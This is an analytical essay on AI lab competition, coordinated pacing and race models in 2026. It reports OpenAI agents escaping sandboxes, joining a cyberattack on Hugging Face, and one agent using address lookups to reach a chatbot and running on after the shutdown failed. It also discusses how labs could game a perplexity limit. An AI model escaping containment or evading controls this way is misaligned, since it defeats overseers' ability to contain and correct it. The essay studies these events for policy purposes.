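- It rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
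- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition would prevent a race to the bottom if every lab obeyed it, since no lab could respond to a rival by lowering its safety standards below the rival's. It would help much less against a single reckless lab, because OpenAI could lower its standards almost to that lab's level. The condition about overall risk is weak because each of several labs might correctly judge that its own adjustment adds little danger, even if all the adjustments together add a lot. Anthropic's 2024 footnote has the same problem, because it also depends on how little one company adds.

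OpenAI's exception applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, which makes it narrower than Anthropic's current policy, version 3.0. That policy does not require Anthropic to delay unless it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful.

Two competing labs wrote very similar exceptions within six months of each other, which supports the strong version. But these clauses only describe what the labs are allowed to do. OpenAI could keep its clause for years without using it, so the clause doesn't show that OpenAI has become less careful.

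### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats his argument that competition can also raise standards, though the November essay mainly calls for laws to slow AI development. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He accepts that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom, but considers the race to the top a powerful way to counteract it.

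In terms of the race models, Amodei is claiming that a lab can benefit from taking care. If a safeguard attracts good researchers, it may slow the lab little or not at all overall, and rivals have a selfish reason to adopt it too. This seems most likely for practices that recruits and customers can see.

His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think the company wants to hear it. Its rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care.

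The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI's version included a rule against further developing any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards, so rivals copied some of the harder commitments too. Some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's for dangerous biological requests. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' policies as a foundation for these laws.

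It is difficult to know how much of this Anthropic caused. The idea came from ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and was already developing a general framework for such policies. The British government was urging companies to adopt them in the autumn of 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written something similar without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later or with weaker rules. Still, the timing fits the race to the top, and no law required these companies to publish a framework in 2023.

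Companies can copy a weaker rule as easily as a stronger one. Anthropic added its exception for cases where rivals are careless six months before OpenAI added its own. There is no proof that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, but the evidence is of the same kind as the evidence that it copied Anthropic's original policy. If Anthropic deserves credit for raising its rivals' standards in 2023, it may also deserve some blame for making looser standards more respectable.

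### Whether a careful lab needs to lead

Amodei concedes that his strategy of being at the front speeds up the whole field, though it also gives Anthropic more power to raise other companies' standards. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies this tradeoff, and says the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

Mowshowitz is less convinced. He argues that by building ever more powerful models, Anthropic encourages its rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence. This is a bad trade if, as he believes, even the best safety practices are far from good enough. Someone who thinks they are nearly good enough, as Amodei does, could reasonably accept some extra speed in exchange for spreading them. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's record is as consistent as Amodei suggests, since it has sometimes made sacrifices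 for safety and sometimes not.

He adds that a lab could pursue a race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but less powerfully. Nobody has measured how much less, but the spread of safety frameworks offers some evidence. It is the best example of rivals following Anthropic, and it began in September 2023, when Anthropic's Claude 2 was behind OpenAI's GPT-4.

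## The attempt by AI companies to slow down together in 2026

Anthropic's current policy obliges it to wait if all its serious rivals are careful, so a lot depends on whether the leading labs can agree to be careful together. They tried to reach such an agreement in the second half of 2026. By early December they had signed an accord at the White House and proposed several kinds of limit, but had not agreed to anything that would slow them down. OpenAI had twice stopped some of its most advanced training without waiting for other labs.

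### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need to buy time, but that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

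The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. If even people who help set the pace feel unable to slow it, the strong version of the claim that competition overrides individual choices gains some support. But signing required little of them. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, every lab would rather all labs be careful than all race, so a lab that would break an agreement has as much reason to sign as one that would keep it.

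Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI suspended some of its training that same month. Gao was probably thinking of a much longer stop, but the suspension suggests that labs had more freedom to act alone than the statement implied.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI tests unreleased models in "sandboxes", computer environments that are meant to be cut off from the internet. In July, thousands of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of one, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and later that month paused training for two weeks. It announced this on 18 August. On 20 September another agent got out, and OpenAI paused training again.

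| | Summer pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks from late July | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models |
| What prompted it | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a coming model called Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities | An agent with no permission to use the internet reached a public chatbot |
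| What did not restart with the rest | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The model involved, which OpenAI planned to replace with a fresh run |

Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued over the summer, so OpenAI never stopped all its work.

The September escape was small, but it exposed a fault in the new safeguards. While working on a search task, the agent found that it could still use the service that looks up internet addresses, and it used this to send its questions to the chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent carried on for another two and a half hours until somebody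 stopped it by hand.

Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the pause to delay later models but not the next ones. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Some of its investors were already unhappy. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, compared with over $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion.

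On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

### What such short pauses can prove

OpenAI stopped twice while it was losing ground to its main rival, although no rival had promised to do the same. If competition fixed the level of care, OpenAI should not have been able to stop. This is better evidence against the strong version than Anthropic's delays, because Anthropic's revenue was growing faster and it could wait more easily.

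But the two pauses lasted 25 days in total. A lab several months ahead of its rivals can lose 25 days and keep its lead, and a lab several months behind was not close to winning even without a pause. The pauses therefore show that competition allows delays of a few weeks, but not that OpenAI would accept a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it.

They are also weak evidence that it matters who runs a lab. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced a Senate investigation and a class-action lawsuit, and continuing as before could have led to a worse incident. Most chief executives in Altman's position would probably have stopped something. On this reading, OpenAI was responding to incentives that the accident had changed.

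OpenAI's behaviour before the accident fits the weak version. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack. Executives nevertheless pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Competition with rivals is the obvious explanation for the hurry, though the report does not establish it.

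Liu quotes some commenters who doubted OpenAI's motives, since outsiders can't easily tell a pause for safety from a training run that has gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Pausing training may have been less of a sacrifice because the company could use its chips elsewhere. Still, OpenAI published embarrassing details of both escapes, which a company trying to hide a disappointing model would be unlikely to do.

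The monitoring may be a better test than the pauses, because a pause is temporary, while monitoring uses computing power every day that a rival without it can use to get ahead. If OpenAI is still monitoring in a few years and its competitors are not, the strong version of the claim that competition overrides individual choices will be hard to defend.

Rivals also couldn't easily see what OpenAI was doing. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, but Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared only on 24 October. In an assurance game, a lab's restraint encourages others only if they know about it.

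### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September between the two pauses, called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also thought that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take control of computers across the entire internet.

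Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat, deceive and hack, so researchers could now use extra time well. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A year or two is roughly 15 to 30 times as long as OpenAI's two pauses combined.

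His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each lab gives an outside team, such as the research organisation METR, the same kind of access that its own employees have. The team checks whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the lab trains its models as well as the finished products.
- *Democratic coordination.* Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
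- *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Washington and Beijing began talking about AI that autumn.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for other companies, and the evaluators had started work by November. It did not commit to a slower pace until others did. Embedding evaluators was the easiest of the three steps for one company to take alone, because it need not delay anything. Amodei cited the precedent of banks, which have worked with resident government supervisors for years. A pacing agreement would depend on the evaluators, because if rivals could trust their reports, each could check that the others were keeping their promises. That might be enough in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

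Amodei argued that OpenAI alone shouldn't be blamed, because milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, placed more responsibility on individual labs. According to a TechSpot headline, he thought labs that couldn't control their systems should shut down. Their disagreement resembles the older one about structural risk. Similar incidents at several companies under the same competitive pressure suggest that the pressure contributed to them.

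Within a few weeks, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had joined Amodei in publicly supporting a slowdown, which meant the heads of four competing labs were in favour. Bloomberg reported on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, that Altman had already told a company meeting about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

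American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to sell less are usually illegal for the same reason as agreements to raise prices, and agreements to delay better products can be illegal too. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for jointly holding back pollution-reducing equipment, and the companies settled. AI companies would be delaying to protect the public rather than at its expense, but that purpose may not make their agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger people. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and said that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exemption.

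Much cooperation on safety is lawful. Companies can usually share research, agree on testing methods or warn each other about attacks. Each can also slow down on its own, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. The legal risk begins when companies promise each other to slow down. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

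On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the parent of Musk's lab. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The case looks difficult to win on public statements alone, because executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it. But it could still make the companies' lawyers nervous about further talks.

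Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let the companies discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right, since Altman's point holds for shared research and testing, but a joint limit on speed would be much riskier without a waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which conversations are legally safe, but it would not protect the companies from private lawsuits, because courts do not have to follow it.

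If the companies all paused together, none would lose ground to the others, but customers could sue them under antitrust law. A company that pauses alone breaks no such law but may fall behind its rivals. Andrew Critch's imaginary company boards also couldn't agree to do what they all wanted, which was to keep checking on their automated chief executives. For the real companies, the obstacle to agreement comes from a statute, and Congress could remove it.

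### The White House accord

President Donald Trump resisted calls for new safety rules and opposed federal legislation on AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" the technology, which he now calls "super intelligence". The same day, he met industry leaders at the White House, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk and Huang signed, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI.

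Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes much of the text. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
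- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But the accord sets no penalties, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, how large a training run may be or how soon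 a model may go on sale.

The auditors check whether a company's controls operate as intended, but the company decides what it intends, so a lab with weak controls could pass as long as they worked as designed. The accord also does not name any auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The resemblance is fairly loose, because an auditor who visits occasionally and reports to the board will see less than an evaluator who works alongside employees.

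The accord would have required little change from most of the companies. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. OpenAI, for example, had an internal mechanism for keeping models off the web, although the agents in the Hugging Face attack got around it.

An accord without penalties does not change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. It could help in an assurance game if it gave each company good reason to expect the others to be careful, but each company's auditors report to its own board, so rivals would learn little from them. The regular meetings might matter more in the long run because they give the companies a place to negotiate. But the accord is not a statute, so it does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law.

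The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu describes him as treating the job as done. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race dynamics would reduce the risks. Congress was not close to providing any of these. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made a congressional task force's earlier recommendations obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

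### Laws and limits proposed in November and December

In November, Amodei shifted from calling for coordination among companies to calling for legislation. He proposed five principles. The law would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people controlling the process, and manage the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily.

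A law would deal with the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute are not making a private agreement. It would also bind labs that refused to join a voluntary pact. Amodei still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wrote that how dangerous AI becomes depends largely on its developers and the societies that govern them. His position is close to the weak version, since he thought choices matter but wanted a law at this stage to make sure that everyone chose well.

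On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They wanted the labs to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

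Such a scheme needs a measure of ability, and they suggested perplexity, an idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next. If it gives the right one a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely options. More generally, for *N* pieces of text with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*:

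perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that alternates between probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Perplexity is an attractive basis for a common rule because labs already calculate it, it is a single number, and it tends to fall as models grow more capable. It would also reflect at least some of the improvements in method that let a lab build a better model with the same chips, which a limit on computing power would miss.

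Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection seems the most serious. Labs usually train a model to predict text first and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. This later training can greatly improve a model's ability to write software or break into computers without making it any better at predicting text. A lab that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's summer pause applied to reinforcement learning, so a perplexity limit would not have restricted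 the training that the company had been worried enough to stop.

Labs could also game the measure. The result depends on which text the model predicts and how the lab divides it into pieces, so two labs' figures are comparable only if an outsider sets both. The record OpenAI published in November measured predictions of its own code, which other labs do not have. A lab could also make its model worse at predicting the test passages while keeping its useful skills. Embedded evaluators might catch this, but the agreement would then depend on their judgement as well as the score.

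The dispute had at least moved on from whether to have a limit to how to measure one. Both companies had an interest in the choice, because a measure that looks neutral may slow one lab more than another. Kaplan's objections are still good, whatever his motives. Publishing Anthropic's figures was also a small step towards letting a rival check the company's progress.

### Whether pacing would protect the leading labs

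Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led people to accuse it of hype and "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because audits and board committees are a smaller burden for a company with billions in revenue than for a new one. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a critic could take as an admission that the proposal serves the companies' commercial interests.

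Pacing would protect the leaders under some rules but not others. Suppose a leading lab has a capability score of 100 and gains 10 points a year, while a smaller lab has a score of 80 and gains 20. The smaller lab will catch up in two years. A rule that halves everyone's speed would protect the leader by doubling this to four years. A rule that stops any lab from passing 100 until it has proved its safeguards would hold back only the leader at first, and the smaller lab could catch up in one year. Altman and Brockman proposed limits of this second kind, although these could still favour large companies if proving safety were very expensive.

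Self-interest also doesn't explain everything the labs did. OpenAI's pauses gave its rivals time to gain on it, and no new rule slowed those rivals down. The July signatories included the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, which were not market leaders and would have had more to gain from catching up. The escapes that prompted the calls for pacing were real. A company may profit from a rule and still be right about the danger, so the better response to the critics is probably to have someone other than the leading labs write the rule.

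### Whether development has slowed

By early December there was little sign that AI development as a whole had slowed. The day after OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. In November it released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

The best measurements support this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR analysed OpenAI's record of its models' loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The automation of research also continued. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent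 in March.

Any effect of the attempt was too small to see in the published record, but these figures don't rule one out. Most of the period they cover came before Amodei's essay, and progress might have been even faster without the pauses. Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing.

The delays that did happen came from companies acting alone. OpenAI stopped twice and held back a model, and Anthropic postponed a stage of training by at least six weeks. Neither company waited for the White House accord, a waiver or a common measure of progress. This is some evidence against the view that labs can slow down only together, though all of these delays were short. In a statement quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI said it would probably have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

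## Two 2026 models of whether rival labs can slow down

In the autumn of 2026, economists published two models that help to judge whether rival labs could hold back for more than a few weeks or months. In one, two firms restrain each other without a law, provided the technology is dangerous enough and each can see what the other is doing. In the other, three labs race almost four times as fast as they would under a common rule that limits them all, and one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what the rule would.

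### Two firms that can change speed at any time

In the 2013 race model, each team chooses its level of care once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, regardless of which firm exceeded the threshold.

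A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Both can race, or both can pace by moving along the threshold at speed *g*, which carries no risk.

Suppose that racing together raises each firm's profits by 10 percent a year, so α − β = 0.1. Let *g* be 0.5 and the discount rate 0.15, and let the hazard be a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. In multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, the two courses are worth:

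pacing = 1/(0.15 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 10

racing = 1/(0.15 − 0.1 + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ)

Racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 5 percent a year. At 4 percent, racing is worth 11.1, so both firms prefer it despite a 33 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and they would race even if they could sign a perfectly enforceable agreement not to. At 7.5 percent, racing is worth only 8, and both would rather pace.

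This comparison shows what the firms would choose together. What each does alone also depends on how much its own progress is worth to it. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, Fudenberg and Koh's conditions give three regions:

| Hazard in the example | General condition | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% a year | λ between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
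| Above 10% a year | λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the joint comparison. If pacing together is worth less than racing together, either firm can stop pacing and do at least as well as it would if both raced.

The upper cutoff is higher because it applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. For each year the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 10 percent of growth, so slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that. When both firms slow, each recovers 5 percent because its rival takes less business from it, which makes slowing worthwhile at half the hazard. Only the leader can lower the hazard alone, since the hazard depends on the more capable firm.

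### The middle region

At a hazard of 7.5 percent, both firms pacing and both firms racing are stable outcomes. If each firm expects its rival to pace as long as it does the same, and to race forever if it stops pacing, both will pace. The threat is believable because racing is a sensible response to a rival that races. But if each expects the other to race regardless, slowing down only gives away the lead, so both race. The chance of disaster within ten years is zero if both pace and 53 percent if both race, even though the firms, their profits and the technology are the same in both cases.

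This is the assurance game again, with firms that can watch and respond to each other. In this region the strong version is wrong, because the firms' expectations of each other, not the incentives, determine the level of care. Replacing one chief executive would not be enough unless the rival noticed and believed the new one would behave differently. A public commitment or visible pause of a few weeks could matter much more than its length suggests if it changed what rivals expected.

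Nobody knows which region AI is in, and labs that are racing could be in either of the first two. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) opens with a little evidence, an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Somebody asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Firms that cared only about profits would not want a joint pause in the racing-only region. So if the two men meant what they said, either the hazard is above the lower cutoff or they care about something besides profits.

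The second possibility could change which outcome firms prefer. At a hazard of 3 percent, racing is worth 12.5 in the example and pacing is worth 10. Suppose a firm also counts the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, and values that harm at seven years of its own profits at the time of the disaster. Racing is then worth slightly less than 10, and the firm would rather that both pace. Seven years of profits is tiny compared with the harm from a global catastrophe, so even weak concern for other people could move firms out of the racing-only region. This is good evidence for the weak version, as long as owners let managers act on that concern.

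### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety research helps because firms then lose less growth by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2 and 4 percent. At a hazard of 4.5 percent, where only racing was possible before, only pacing is possible now.

A more dangerous technology also favours pacing, because firms have more to lose. This assumes that people respond to the danger, but the players in the laboratory race hardly did.

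Pacing is harder to start once both firms are above the threshold, because they have to pause until safety catches up, and the models they have already built remain dangerous in the meantime. With a hazard of 7.5 percent, two evenly matched firms will wait only if safety takes less than about two years to catch up. If it takes longer, each firm does better to keep racing, whatever it expects the other to do.

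The leader also has to give up its lead in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. It holds back while the other firm races to catch up, and only then do the two move together. This kind of pacing would therefore work against the biggest labs, although critics say that pacing would protect them.

### What firms hide from each other

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm that breaks the agreement can race in secret for that long and be (1 − *g*)*L* ahead when its rival finds out. The rival may then race too, but it cannot close the gap.

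The lag matters only between the two cutoffs, where it must be short enough for pacing to survive. Below the lower cutoff, the firms would not pace even if they could see everything, and above the upper one, they can sustain pacing however long the lag is. With the numbers above, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about six years at a hazard of 7.5 percent, about one year at 5.5 percent, and about ten weeks at 5.1 percent. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, each of these lags would be a tenth as long. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, and an agreement to pace would survive a lag of that length in some of these cases but not in others.

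Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. This supports Amodei's proposal more than the White House accord, whose auditors report to each company's own board. But in their model, hidden capabilities are harmless until release, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. A firm racing in secret would therefore face the risk before it earned anything from its new AI models, which makes cheating less attractive than it is in their model.

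*Racing to Ruin*, the two economists' earlier paper, gives a reason for caution about transparency. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay, and each firm fears that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is very low, both firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is very high, a firm can benefit from stopping first. At levels of trust in between, the firms may stop together or never stop.

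Learning sooner that a rival has stopped makes stopping first safer, but it also makes it more attractive to keep racing and wait for confirmation. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would stop. If the paper's unit of time is a year, the two can still stop together when the average delay in learning of a stop is longer than about 2.3 years. With a delay between about seven months and 2.3 years, both race to ruin. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the delay is shorter than about seven months. Slightly better monitoring could therefore do harm. But this result depends on stops being permanent, and OpenAI restarted its training twice in 2026, so the later model probably fits AI companies better.

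### A contest among three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, is a numerical model of a race among three labs, each of which chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. The race runs through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, and 5 percent of it goes to safety research. Each year of that research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds, so slower labs know more about safety by the time their models become dangerous.

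In this model, three labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of everything at stake, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to win it. A one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. A disaster at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes.

Labs speed up for two reasons. Each gains by taking winning chances from the others, and each bears only a third of the loss from the danger it adds, because the other two labs would lose their stakes as well. Arriving a month sooner gains a lab 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 percent comes from having its money earlier and 2.5 percent from better odds. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard over the whole period by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, no lab gains on another and the whole loss counts, so a cut of 0.25 points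 is enough.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes one force or both.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts the danger to all, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts only its own losses | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
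| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take three times as much risk for any given prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap.

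The common rule in this model is close to a halt at first, since a lab that spends 0.06 percent of its computing power on capabilities does very little capabilities research. Gan assumes that companies would keep doubling their computing power for 69 months, after which 0.06 percent of it would be more than a lab's entire original supply. A rule that delays arrival by at most a year is closer to what Amodei asked for, and it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

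In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. Two labs would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and face a 53 percent risk, while four would spend 95 percent and face an 81 percent risk. Unlike the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, these labs do not have to divide a fixed pool of resources, so the added danger comes from their incentives.

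### When one lab holds back

Gan next fixes one lab at a low research share and lets the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' share | Risk | Risk if the same limit bound all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, one lab acting alone achieves between 27 and 30 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Gan rightly calls this much less than a common rule would achieve, but 18 percentage points is a lot of risk for one company to remove. If the strong version of the claim that competition overrides individual choices were true, the restrained lab's rivals would make up the difference, but here they slow down a little.

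At 0.06 percent, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent. But its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth, because everyone is more likely to survive and the lab keeps the part of its business that doesn't depend on winning. Investors who think the chance of catastrophe is small would expect a much larger loss.

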